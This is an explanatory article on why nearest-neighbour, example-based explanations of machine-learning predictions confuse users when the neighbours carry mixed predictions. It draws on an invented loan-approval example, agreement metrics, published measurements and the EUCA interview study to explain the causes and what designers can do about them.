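# Example-based explanations with mixed predictions: why they confuse users and what designers can do

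## What an example-based explanation shows

An example-based explanation justifies a machine-learning model's output by pointing to other cases and their outcomes. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that classifies an image as a cat because similar past images were also cats. Estate agents use similar reasoning when they price a house from recent sales of houses like it, called comparables. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to explaining AI decisions and describes the inference behind it. A person who sees that the example resembles the case in question expects the model's outputs for the two to be close, and perhaps the true values as well.

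The format appeals to designers because it requires no technical knowledge. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report that people in user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. However, in *Position*, Dodge (2022) describes two studies in which people judged such explanations the least fair of four kinds.

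Software picks examples that resemble the case at hand, regardless of what the model predicted for them. A set of examples may therefore include several different predictions, and the reader may be unable to tell which one the model made for the case at hand.

### Predictions and ground-truth labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) gives the example of malware detection, where the inputs might be PDF files and the classes "benign" and "malicious". The classifier learns from training cases, each of which pairs an input with its recorded class. A neural network classifier starts training with random internal settings. The network computes a probability for every class, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the recorded class, and the training procedure adjusts the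 settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can take an input from outside the training data and output the class with the highest probability.

A model's output is its prediction, and the class on record is the ground-truth label. The two can differ. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years; the ground truth is whether the student did. The glossary also tabulates a classifier's results for iris flowers. Of 138 flowers with the ground-truth label Virginica, the model predicted Virginica for 109, Versicolor for 27 and Setosa for 2. Labels can also be wrong, because universities make clerical errors and human raters disagree, so "ground truth" means only the outcome recorded as correct in the data.

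The query case is the input whose prediction needs explaining. Its features, $x$, are the facts that describe it, such as a patient's age and blood sugar, and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. A query case rarely has a ground-truth label yet. For example, nobody knows whether a current student will graduate. Much of the confusion over mixed examples arises because a stored case has two outcomes: the label on record and the model's prediction for that case.

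### Distance, neighbours and embeddings

To find similar cases, a program needs a number for how far apart two cases are. The simplest choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. The program takes the difference on each feature $r$, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the root:

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_r \left(x^{(r)} - x'^{(r)}\right)^2}$$

Two houses that differ by three rooms and by four kilometres from the city centre are 5 units apart in Euclidean distance. If the kilometres are converted to metres, the distance becomes about 4,000 and the difference in rooms barely affects it. Designers can rescale or weight the features to avoid this, but the weights are a judgement about what matters. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) doubts that default distances usually capture similarity meaningfully, since features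 differ in importance and one feature can change how much another should count.

The method of k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) ranks the stored cases by a chosen measure of distance from the query case and keeps the closest $k$, which are called the neighbours. A traveller who asks a phone for the three closest cafés is running this search with $k = 3$. Dodge lists three ways of drawing the neighbourhood. A designer can fix its size and report whatever falls inside, widen it until it holds $k$ cases of any outcome, or widen it until it holds $k$ cases of one particular outcome. A traveller who asks for the three closest *open* cafés is using the third method, and those cafés may be farther away.

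Feature-by-feature subtraction works poorly for photographs and texts. Moving a cat slightly to the left in a picture changes a great many pixels, though the picture still shows the same cat. An alternative is to compare cases using a trained neural network. Each layer of the network turns the input into a new list of numbers, and an embedding is the list that represents a case inside the network. Google's *Embeddings*, a page from an online course, explains the idea with food. On a single scale of "sandwichness", a hot dog scores 0.2 and an apple strudel 0.5, so they are 0.3 apart. Adding a scale of "dessertness", on which the hot dog scores −0.5 and the strudel 0.3, increases the distance to about 0.85. Real embeddings have hundreds of such scales, few of which anyone can name. They also depend on the task. Cereal and breakfast sausage would probably be close together in a model that suggests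 dishes by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest.

The choice of space affects which examples are retrieved. Hanawa and colleagues retrieved the closest training case for each query case and checked whether its ground-truth label matched the model's prediction for the query. With Euclidean distance between raw inputs, the two matched 61.5% of the time on average. With the same distance between embeddings from the network's last hidden layer, the figure rose to 88.0%, which still left about one closest case in eight with a label that differed from the prediction.

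### Similar, typical and counterfactual examples

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) is a design framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, developed with the help of 32 lay participants. It distinguishes three kinds of example. In the formulas below, $S$ is the set of available cases, $d$ is a distance and $t = f(x)$ is the prediction for the query case.

A similar example is a case with the smallest distance to the query case:

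$$\arg\min_{x_i \in S} \; d(x_i, x)$$

For a house on the market, the example could be a house of similar size and age in a neighboring area. The formula doesn't include the model $f$. Jin and colleagues measure $d$ between inputs, so the prediction for $x_i$ doesn't affect the choice and may or may not match $t$. Poché and colleagues consider this one of the format's major limitations, because an example that should reassure a user about the decision becomes confusing when the model's prediction for it is different.

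A typical example represents a predicted class:

$$\arg\max_{x_i \in S} \; p\left(f(x_i) = t\right)$$

The typical example is the case for which the model gives outcome $t$ the highest probability. For a prediction of diabetes, it could be a patient with high blood sugar and an abnormal haemoglobin A1C result. The choice of example depends on the query case only through $t$, so two patients with little in common would get the same typical example if the model predicted diabetes for both.

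Designers who choose examples that are more typical of a class give up some similarity to the case being explained. Ford and Keane (2025) found this trade-off in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, which used handwritten digits in the Kannada script of southern India. They built a prototype for each digit from the median value of every pixel across its training images, then selected images close to the prototype in the regions that matter most for that digit. They compared these images with ordinary nearest neighbours for 100 test images, half of which the model had classified wrongly. The selected images were farther from the test image than the nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) but closer to the prototype of the predicted class (4.14 against 5.55).

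A counterfactual example is the closest case with a different prediction:

$$\arg\min_{x_i \in S} \; d(x_i, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i) \neq t$$

Jin and colleagues write the condition as a particular other outcome $t'$, which the designer or user can choose. If the model predicts diabetes for a patient, the counterfactual example could be someone with nearly the same features but lower blood sugar, for whom it predicts good health. Some methods invent such a case. Others, including the version Poché and colleagues give, search only stored cases and return the nearest unlike neighbour.

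| Kind | Features, against the query case | Prediction, against the query case | Main uses, according to Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close | Same or different | Checking a decision |
| Typical | Close or distant | Same | Checking a decision; revealing bias |
| Counterfactual | Close | Different | Telling similar cases apart; learning how to change an outcome |

The definitions of similar and counterfactual examples overlap. If the nearest neighbour of a query case has a different prediction, it is both the most similar example and the counterfactual one. An interface could then show the same patient as support for the prediction or as a contrast to it, and viewers could tell which only from the caption.

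### Neighbours that explain and neighbours that decide

In many systems, the model makes its prediction before the search for examples begins. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) calls one such arrangement a twin system. In its illustration, a neural network predicts the price of a house, and the designers extract from the network an estimate of how much each feature counts. A separate k-NN module, running on the same dataset, uses those weights to find comparable houses, which serve as the explanation. Among 1,102 search results, Keane and Kenny identified 34 papers that fitted this definition, describing 21 distinct systems.

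The other design computes the prediction from the neighbours. A plain k-NN classifier gives the query case the most common class among its neighbours' ground-truth labels, and Papernot and McDaniel apply the same idea to the layers of a neural network.

A mixed set of neighbours means something different in a plain k-NN classifier than in a twin system. Suppose three of five neighbours have one label and two have another. If the model is a plain k-NN classifier, a reader who knows this can work out the prediction by counting the labels. In a twin system, the neural network makes its prediction without using that count, so it may predict the label that only two neighbours have, or one that none of them has.

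Dodge concludes that designers should not use neighbours to explain a model unless the model is k-NN or something close to it. Otherwise the explanation is unsound, in the sense that it implies a way of deciding that the model does not use. That would rule out these explanations for most systems, because k-NN had no category of its own in the 2021 Kaggle data on machine-learning methods that Dodge cites, so it can account for at most the 3.3% under "other". Hüllermeier would let the neighbours stand in for the real model, because most learning methods tend to put similar cases in the same class, though every classifier must separate some similar pairs. This defence seems reasonable when a query case and its neighbours all have the same prediction. It is weakest when the predictions are mixed, because the model has then separated cases that the distance measure treats as alike.

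### Three things that can be mixed

Because each stored case has both a prediction and a ground-truth label, a set of neighbours can be mixed in its predictions, in its labels, or in whether the model was right. Take a patient for whom a model predicts diabetes, and three invented sets of neighbours:

| Set | Predictions | Ground-truth labels | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diabetes, diabetes, diabetes | diabetes, diabetes, healthy | yes, yes, no |
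| B | diabetes, diabetes, healthy | diabetes, diabetes, healthy | yes, yes, yes |
| C | diabetes, diabetes, healthy | diabetes, diabetes, diabetes | yes, yes, no |

In set A the model makes the same prediction for all the neighbours and is wrong about one, which is a reason to doubt its prediction for the query case too. In set B the model is right about every neighbour, and the patient resembles both sick and healthy people. In set C all the neighbours are ill, but the model predicts that one is healthy. The agreement rate, which is the share of shown neighbours with the same prediction as the query case, is 100% for set A and 67% for the other two. Set A therefore scores higher than set B despite the model's error.

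When there are only two possible outcomes, a set of neighbours that is mixed in its predictions, its labels or whether the model was right must be mixed in at least two of these. For example, if the predictions are all the same but the labels differ, the model must have been right on some neighbours and wrong on others. With three or more outcomes, the model can make the same prediction for every neighbour and be wrong each time, even though the labels differ.

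One explanation that Dodge reproduces shows how easily mixed labels can be confused with mixed predictions. According to its text, the training data contained ten people identical to a person named Iliana, and six of them reoffended. An ordinary classifier gives identical predictions for people with identical features, so the six-to-four split is entirely in the labels.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, avoided the ambiguity by showing both outcomes. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or which of five professions an online biography described. They saw the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the ground-truth label. The researchers chose this display because neighbours whose prediction and label differ help people see how the model makes mistakes.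 An interface loses that information if it shows only one outcome per neighbour and doesn't identify it as a prediction or a label. "Diabetes, diabetes, healthy" could then be the labels for set A, the predictions for set C, or either one for set B.

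## How similar cases come to have different predictions

Consider an invented model that decides loan applications from an applicant's income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The model approves a loan when income minus debt is at least 1. Its probability of approval comes from a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{income} - \text{debt} - 1)}}$$

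The query case is an applicant with an income of 6.0 and a debt of 4.8. The difference is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, so the model approves the loan. A loan officer wants to know why, so the software looks for five similar past applicants.

### Retrieval step by step

The software first represents each case as a list of numbers. Here the numbers are income and debt, while an image model would supply an embedding. The software then measures the distance from the query case to every stored case. Applicant A, with an income of 5.7 and a debt of 4.9, is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.32$ away. Finally, the software keeps the $k$ closest cases and attaches an outcome to each. In this example, $k$ is 5 and the outcomes are the model's predictions.

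| Neighbour | Income, debt | Distance | Income minus debt | Probability of approval | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7, 4.9 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Declined |
| B | 6.3, 4.6 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.67 | Approved |
| C | 6.1, 5.2 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.48 | Declined |
| D | 5.6, 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.38 | Declined |
| E | 6.5, 4.9 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.65 | Approved |

Three of the five neighbours, including the closest, have outcomes that differ from the model's decision. The search has still worked as intended, because the software chooses the neighbours without using the model's prediction for the query case and adds their outcomes only afterwards. If the bank replaced the model with one that declined this applicant, the same five people would appear. Using an embedding would make the distances depend on the model, but the search would still not check which outcome the model gave the query case.

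*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same steps for image classifiers. Its procedure takes the stored images and labels, the network, a choice of layer, a distance measure, $k$ and the query image, but not the network's prediction for that image. It attaches ground-truth labels to the neighbours, so a designer who wants predictions instead has to run the neighbours through the model, as Bilgin and Gunestas (2021) did in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*. Some methods do check predictions, such as the one in *Example-Based Explainable AI and its Application for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2023), which requires similar cases to have the same predicted class before it compares distances.

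The cut at $k$ can also be arbitrary. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) points out that several cases may lie at the same distance, so the $k$ closest are not always a unique set. The paper's definition breaks such ties in favour of the positive class. A tool that breaks them by row order could show a mixed set or a unanimous one depending on how someone sorted the data.

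### Measuring agreement

For a query case $x$ with neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the agreement rate is

$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = f(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise. In the loan example it is 2/5, or 0.4. The value depends on the cut: it would be 0 with one neighbour, 0.5 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four.

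Researchers have more often measured related quantities that use ground-truth labels. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026), a paper on splitting a network's prediction into contributions from its features, defines neighbourhood class purity as the share of neighbours whose label matches the class predicted for the query case. Another measure, k-Disagreeing Neighbours, is the share of neighbours whose label differs from the query case's own label. The survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) credits it to Smith and colleagues (2014) and describes it as a very effective measure of how hard a case is to classify.

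A real set of neighbours shows how these measures can differ. Bilgin and Gunestas trained a small network on iris measurements and examined one of the two test flowers, out of 50, that it got wrong. The flower was a Versicolor, and the network predicted Virginica. Among the 11 closest training flowers:

- The network predicted Virginica for eight, so the agreement rate is 0.73.
- Nine had the label Virginica, so the purity is 0.82.
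- The same nine had a different label from the query flower, so k-Disagreeing Neighbours is also 0.82.

The nine Virginica labels count as support for the prediction under purity, but as a sign of a difficult case under k-Disagreeing Neighbours, and the query flower was indeed difficult. However, k-Disagreeing Neighbours requires the query case's label, which a system in use rarely has. Purity doesn't require it, and it differs from the agreement rate only where the model is wrong about a neighbour, as it was about the closest flower, a Virginica for which the network predicted Versicolor. Purity is therefore a reasonable substitute for the agreement rate when a model makes few errors on its stored cases.

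### The effect of showing more neighbours

A larger set of neighbours has more chances to include one that contradicts the query case's prediction. If each neighbour matched that prediction independently with probability $p$, a set of $k$ neighbours would include at least one contradiction with probability $1 - p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, this is 19% for sets of two and 41% for sets of five. Nearly all sets with a contradiction are mixed. When there are only two possible outcomes, the exceptions are sets in which every neighbour contradicts the prediction, which make up 1% of all pairs and almost no sets of five.

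In practice, matches are not independent, because all the neighbours come from the same small area around the query case. Suppose 80% of query cases lie deep inside a region where the model always gives the same answer, so every neighbour matches. The other 20% lie near a decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, and each neighbour has an even chance of matching. The average chance of a match is still 0.9, but only 15% of sets of two and 19% of sets of five contain a contradiction, all for query cases near the boundary. Users would see mixed sets less often than the simple formula predicts, but mainly when the model's decision was close. With two possible outcomes, showing two neighbours instead of five would lower the share of mixed sets from 19% to 10%, but in another 5% of cases both neighbours would contradict the prediction.

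Measurements show the same clustering. Hanawa and colleagues tested a network that sorts questions by type, and measured similarity by the distance between embeddings. The closest stored question had the predicted label for 89% of query questions. If matches were independent at that rate, all ten closest questions would have the predicted label 31% of the time, but they did 68% of the time.

Caicedo and colleagues measured purity among eight neighbours for 10,000 photographs in 200 classes. With the network's ordinary embeddings, the median purity was 0.875, or seven neighbours out of eight, but the average was 0.654. The lower half of the photographs must therefore have had an average purity of at most 0.43, which means that mixed labels were concentrated in part of the data.

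### Query cases near a decision boundary

In the loan example, the decision boundary is the line where income minus debt equals 1. The query case is 0.14 from that line, less than half the distance to its closest neighbour. If we draw a circle centred on the query case and passing through neighbour E, about a third of its area lies on the declined side. If past applicants were spread evenly over the circle, about a third of them would have the opposite prediction.

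Neighbours are certain to have the same prediction as the query case only when all of them are closer to it than the decision boundary is. Poché and colleagues warn that where stored cases are sparse, the retrieved cases may be far from the query case. More data helps because it brings the neighbours closer, but in any finite dataset some query cases will still be closer to the boundary than to their neighbours.

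The clearest sign of this cause is a predicted probability close to the threshold, or two leading classes with nearly equal probabilities. The neighbours' probabilities also help to identify it. The model gives the query case 0.55 and applicant A 0.45, which is a small difference, yet one is labelled "approved" and the other "declined". Caicedo and colleagues show a photograph of a triumphal arch that their network called a suspension bridge with a probability of only 0.54. Its neighbours included bridges, arches, fountains and viaducts.

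Bilgin and Gunestas look for the boundary differently, by counting the neighbours whose label differs from the query case's and whose label the model predicts correctly. Eight of the 11 iris flowers met both conditions, and a plot of the petal measurements placed the query flower near the border between Versicolor and Virginica. The count alone is weaker evidence, because they read a majority of such neighbours as a sign that the query case is either near a boundary or an outlier, and they needed the plot to tell which. The count also requires the query case's true label, so it suits an audit of past errors better than a live explanation.

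### Distances that ignore what the model uses

The loan model uses only the difference between income and debt. An applicant with an income of 10.0 and a debt of 8.8 has the same difference as the query case and gets the same probability, 0.55. But this applicant is 5.7 away in Euclidean distance and would not appear among the neighbours. Irrelevant features make the problem worse. If the records included age in years, the closest cases to a 40-year-old would mostly be other people of about 40, with widely varying incomes and debts. Their predictions could be mixed even if the query case were far from the boundary.

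A mixed set alongside a confident prediction is therefore a reason to suspect that the distance measure is causing the mixture. Designers can test this by repeating the search with a measure based on what the model uses. If the mixture disappears, the original measure probably caused it. In the loan example, they could rank applicants by how much their income minus debt differs from the query case's. C would then be the closest of the five neighbours, at 0.3, and the model still declines C. The query case is only 0.2 from the boundary on this scale, so its closeness to the boundary is still a cause of the mixture.

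Distances between raw inputs contain no information about the model, so when Hanawa and colleagues used them to rank stored cases, a trained network and a network with random settings gave identical rankings. Embeddings did better on average, but the gain varied widely between datasets. The table gives the percentage of query cases for which the closest case, or all ten closest, had the label predicted for the query. All figures use Euclidean distance, and the embeddings come from the last hidden layer.

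| Data and network | Closest case, raw inputs | Closest case, embeddings | All ten, raw inputs | All ten, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93% | 99% | 63% | 95% |
| Photographs, small network | 26% | 75% | 0% | 30% |
| Photographs, large network | 26% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| News headlines | 39% | 84% | 0% | 48% |
| Vehicle data in a table | 65% | 72% | 9% | 19% |

The photographs are from CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. The small network was 72% accurate on them and the large one 89%. The contrast between the two networks suggests that how much an embedding helps depends on how well the network has learned to separate the classes. The gain was small for the vehicle data, whose raw features are already meaningful measurements.

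Bilgin and Gunestas give an example from the same collection, in which the first test photograph shows a cat. The three closest training images by pixel distance showed a deer and two birds, while the three closest by distance between embeddings showed two cats and a deer.

The choice of layer also affects which cases count as similar. Dong and colleagues searched for neighbours of a photograph of a blue car at each of a network's 20 convolutional layers. The earliest layers returned images with similar colours, and middle layers returned cars with similar fronts. Layer 15 returned images from several other classes. Predictions based on the neighbours' labels also became much less accurate at that layer, but at layers 16 and 19 they were about as accurate as the network's own. A designer who picks a layer without checking could therefore introduce mixed predictions that a nearby layer would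 avoid.

A distance measure can also hide a useful mixture. Caicedo and colleagues compared photographs by how much each part of the network contributed to the predicted class. Average purity rose from 0.654 to 0.713, and the median reached 1.0. But because the prediction helps determine the distance, this method can select neighbours that support a wrong prediction. For example, the network classified a picket fence as a space heater with a probability of 0.90, and the new distance returned four space heaters. The neighbours from the ordinary embedding included two picket fences, which could have warned a user about the mistake.

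### Rare classes and closely related classes

Sometimes too few stored cases share the query case's prediction to fill the display. If the model predicts a class for only three stored cases and the interface shows five neighbours, the agreement rate for a query case with that prediction cannot exceed 0.6, whatever the distance. The shortage can be worse within a particular neighbourhood. *Nearest Neighbor Classification based on Imbalanced Data* (2022) explains that the neighbourhood of a query case may contain no examples of a rare class even when that class is highly probable there.

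Napierala and Stefanowski developed a way to describe how cases of a rare class are positioned relative to other cases, a subject they also discuss in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers* (2015). According to *Radial-Based Undersampling for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2019), a case is "safe" if four or five of its five nearest neighbours share its label, "borderline" if two or three do, "rare" if one does and an "outlier" if none do. If the model predicted every label correctly, a borderline case would have an agreement rate of 0.4 or 0.6 and an outlier a rate of 0.

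*SMOClust* (2023) applied this method to data that arrives in batches. In five sources, including Amazon and Twitter data, the rare class consisted mainly of borderline, rare and outlier cases. In most versions of another dataset, Covtype, it consisted mainly of safe cases. So an uncommon class can still form a compact group whose members are each other's neighbours. The analysis left out batches with fewer than six cases of the rare class, because those cases would always appear to be rare or outlier cases.

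A designer can check for this cause by counting the stored cases with the predicted class and seeing how far the search must widen to find $k$ of them. A very wide search suggests a shortage, but it could also mean that the model was wrong to predict the rare class, so this check alone can't confirm the cause.

Closely related classes can produce mixtures even when examples are plentiful. Caicedo and colleagues searched 100,000 stored photographs, an average of 500 for each of 200 classes. Their network correctly identified an Arabian camel with a probability of 0.91, yet its neighbours in the ordinary embedding included African elephants. A poncho, identified with a probability of 0.82, had vestments and fur coats among its neighbours. The network assigned a fairly high probability to the correct class in both cases, so a close decision is not the obvious explanation. The neighbours resembled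 the query image in ways that did not matter for the choice between classes, such as showing a large animal outdoors. Designers can test for this by merging related classes and recalculating the agreement rate. If merging "poncho", "vestment" and "fur coat" into "clothing" removes the mixture, the narrow categories were at least part of the cause.

### Wrong labels and missing information

Errors in the records can directly give similar cases different labels, but they can affect the predictions only if the model learns from them in training. Caicedo and colleagues found an image that was probably mislabelled "rugby ball". Their network predicted "seashore", and almost all the image's neighbours were beach scenes under both of the distance measures they tried. The suspect label belonged to the query image, but a stored image with the same error could appear as the only "rugby ball" among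 the neighbours of a beach photograph.

A label that differs from both the model's prediction and the labels of nearby cases is worth checking. k-Disagreeing Neighbours can find such cases in stored data, where labels are available. A high value does not prove that the label is wrong. *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation* (2020), a paper on verifying signatures, uses the measure because it captures overlap between classes and correlates with how often a case is misclassified. Difficult cases therefore also score highly, even when their labels are correct. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) notes that isolated cases of a rare class may also be valid examples of a subgroup that the data barely covers. Deleting every case whose label differs from those of its neighbours would make displays more uniform but could remove the only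 examples of that subgroup.

Some labels are questionable without being clerical errors. In one of Hanawa and colleagues' examples, the network correctly classed the query, a headline about John Kerry's lead in a Californian poll, as "World". The closest headline by embedding distance, about a hurricane approaching Florida, was labelled "Sci/Tech". The two categories overlap, and another editor might have filed the hurricane under "World".

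Labels can also be correct but depend on information the model never received. Suppose two past applicants each had an income of 6.0 and a debt of 4.8. A human loan officer approved one after reading a letter from a guarantor and turned down the other, who had no guarantor. The records include both decisions, but the model's features don't include the letter. As with the ten people identical to Iliana, only the labels are mixed. No distance computed from income and debt can separate these applicants.

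Missing information can indirectly lead to different predictions for similar cases. If loan officers approved about half of the applicants with similar incomes and debts, a model that fits the data well will give each of them an approval probability near 0.5. Small differences in income or debt then put neighbouring applicants on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Adding a feature for guarantors might resolve the uncertainty, but collecting more cases with the same two features would not.

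Distinguishing missing information from wrong labels requires checking the full records behind nearly identical cases with different labels. If the records support both labels, the model lacks a relevant feature. If they contradict one label, that label is wrong. Several causes can also occur together. For example, a classifier that processes one heartbeat at a time may have few examples of an abnormal beat and no information about the rhythm around it.

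## Why users cannot tell what the model decided

A developer with access to the data and the model can investigate why a set of neighbours is mixed, but a user usually sees only the examples and their outcomes. In the EUCA study, Jin and colleagues asked 32 people without technical training about such examples, and some found it confusing when similar cases had different predictions.

### The EUCA interviews

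Jin and colleagues recruited the participants in 2019 through online community boards and posters in libraries and community centres around Vancouver. They were between 19 and 73 years old, and half were women. Only six used AI at work or in daily life, for things like playing music or navigating traffic.

The researchers wrote four scenarios in which participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, to predict their risk of diabetes, to decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or to identify birds while preparing for a biology exam. The model predicts a number in the house and diabetes tasks and a class in the other two. Each scenario came with several reasons for wanting an explanation, such as deciding whether to trust the AI or dealing with an unexpected prediction.

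Each paper card showed what one form of explanation might look like. Of the twelve forms, three used features, three used examples and two used rules. The other four gave background: the input, the model's output, its performance and its training data. The researchers chose a few features for each task, such as the size and age of a house, and filled in the templates by hand rather than generating the content with a model.

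Each interview had two rounds and lasted 67 minutes on average. In the first round, before seeing any cards, participants said what information they would want. The second began with a five-minute tutorial on the cards, according to *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a later report on the same interviews. The interviewer answered questions and checked that participants understood the cards. Participants then chose and ranked the cards that would help with each goal, and explained their choices. They could also alter cards or draw new ones.

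The researchers transcribed 2,175 minutes of interviews and sorted the comments by theme. Two of them first coded the same transcript separately and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they clarified the themes, kappa rose to 0.88 on two more transcripts.

### What participants liked about similar examples

Similar examples were popular. Jin and colleagues report that participants included the similar-example card in 110 of their 248 card selections. Only feature attribution, which shows how much each feature mattered, was included more often, in 143. Participant P16 said that similar examples "intuitively" made sense, and P02 compared them to the way people make decisions.

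Participants also used the examples to check the model. P14 noted that the bird recogniser was only 85% accurate and wanted to see similar birds and "what AI thinks they are". P04 wanted to look at similar houses and reconsider the price if the model's estimate differed from P04's own.

P01 had a more specific use in mind. When the model named an unexpected bird, seeing P01's own answer among the similar examples would help show whether the model was "completely unreliable" or only needed some improvement. This check works only if the examples can include cases with a different prediction from the query case. Suppose the model predicts "finch" and the user thinks the bird is an indigo bunting. If the software showed only birds that the model calls finches, the user's answer could never appear, however close the model had come to choosing it.

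### What confused them

Jin and colleagues report that participants "easily got confused" when the similar examples had different predictions. They quote two people who were discussing whether to trust the bird recogniser. P26 complained that the card was "not really telling you" whether the bird was a particular species, and pointed to one prediction after another as possibilities. P05 said the card had "too many choices" and was "too confusing".

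P05 did not object to every display with several answers. When discussing how to tell similar birds apart, P05 expected an uncertain model to "give choices", with a percentage for each species. The output card in the bird task similarly listed the model's top three predictions and their likelihoods. That list ranks possible answers for the query bird, whereas the predictions on the similar-example card belong to other birds, and the user has to work out what they imply for the query. P05's two comments suggest that the lack of a link to the query bird was a bigger problem than the number of species, although one person's remarks are weak evidence.

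The type of prediction may also matter. If similar houses have predicted prices of $640,000 and $660,000, a user can reasonably guess that their house is worth something in between. P04 described the similar-example card in roughly these terms, as a set of comparable houses whose prices one could check. But a user who sees a finch and an indigo bunting can't average the two species. This could explain why both complaints came from the bird task, but Jin and colleagues did not test it.

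Not everyone reacted as P26 and P05 did. P16 liked the "good variety of similar birds" on the card and said it increased their trust in the bird recogniser.

### The question users ask and the one the examples answer

A user who asks for an explanation wants to know what the model decided for the query case and why. A set of neighbours shows only the outcomes of similar cases, so the user must assume that the model treats the query case as it treated the neighbours. People can make this assumption without noticing when all the neighbours have the same outcome, but it leads to several answers at once when the outcomes are mixed.

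Example-based explanations don't show why the model made its decision, even when the neighbours agree. *Explainable AI Design Cards*, a set of cards for interface designers, recommends them for individual outcomes but lists this as a drawback. P16 made a similar remark about the EUCA cards. Jin and colleagues observed that participants filled the gap by comparing the cases and imagining how the model might have reached its decision. Two people who look at the same mixed set could therefore imagine different decision processes and so infer different predictions.

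Users may also disagree about whether the outcomes on the card are predictions or ground-truth labels. P14 took them to be the model's predictions, which is how Jin and colleagues describe the format. In the diabetes task, P16 seems to have taken them as ground truth. After reading about a patient who "sounds a lot like me", P16 reasoned that they could also get diabetes because it had "happened to this person". If the outcome was a prediction, P16 mistook the model's guess for a fact about the patient.

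P26's complaint may also involve the question of what the bird is. Someone studying for a biology exam needs to know that, and the model's decision is only a clue. Knowing for certain that the model had predicted "finch" would not tell P26 whether the bird was a finch.

### Three readings of the loan example

In the loan example, the model approves the query case but declines three of its five neighbours, A, C and D. Suppose a loan officer sees the neighbours and their predictions but not the model's decision on the query case. The officer could infer that decision from the nearest case or from the majority, or could conclude, like P26, that the model could have decided either way.

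With these five neighbours, the nearest case and the majority both point to "declined", which is wrong. The nearest case and the majority can also conflict. If applicant A were missing from the records and the software showed three neighbours instead of five, the officer would see B, C and D. The model approves B, the nearest of the three, but declines C and D.

| Reading | Neighbours A to E | Neighbours B, C and D |
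|---|---|---|
| Follow the nearest case | Declined | Approved |
| Follow the majority | Declined | Declined |
| Anything is possible | No answer | No answer |
| The model's actual prediction | Approved | Approved |

Following the majority is sensible if the officer believes that the model is a plain k-NN classifier and that the outcomes are ground-truth labels. Many people would instead follow the nearest case, as they would a precedent. The list of neighbours doesn't show that either rule is wrong for this model. If the officer concludes that the model could have made any decision, she avoids a mistake but learns nothing about what it decided.

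A more careful officer might compare the numbers. A and D, whom the model declines, have lower incomes and higher debts than the query case, and B, whom it approves, has a higher income and a lower debt. None of these decisions is surprising, so the officer turns to C and E. Suppose the officer correctly guesses that the model subtracts debt from income and approves anyone above some cut-off. The difference is 0.9 for C, whom the model declines, and 1.6 for E, whom it approves, so the cut-off lies somewhere between the two. The query case, at 1.2, could be on either side of it. Even a careful officer therefore cannot tell from the five neighbours which decision the model made.

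*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures this problem with a consistency test, which checks how often cases that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction. For nearest-neighbour explanations, the test compares all the cases that share a nearest example. Suppose a new applicant has an income of 5.9 and a debt of 5.0. Past applicant A is the closest to both the new applicant and the query case, so software that shows one neighbour would give both people the same explanation. But the model approves the query case and declines the new applicant. When consistency is low, users cannot rely on the example to infer the prediction.

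### Not knowing the prediction and doubting it

P26's complaint could mean that P26 did not know which species the model had predicted, or that P26 knew but found that the similar birds did not support the prediction. These problems need different remedies.

Participants could choose similar examples without the model's prediction, because the output had its own card. In describing the materials, Jin and colleagues do not say whether the similar-example card repeated the prediction for the query case. Participants could combine the two cards, but they often left out the output card. Jin and colleagues report that it appears in 89 of the 248 selections, and in 20 of the 38 that concerned trust. Some participants placed the input card beside the examples for comparison. That card describes the features of the query case, so a screen laid out this way would show how the cases resemble each other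 but not what the model decided.

A designer can fix this by printing the prediction next to the query case and labelling it as the model's decision. The loan officer would then read "Approved" above five example applicants, three of whom the model declined. The officer would know the decision, but the examples would seem inconsistent with it.

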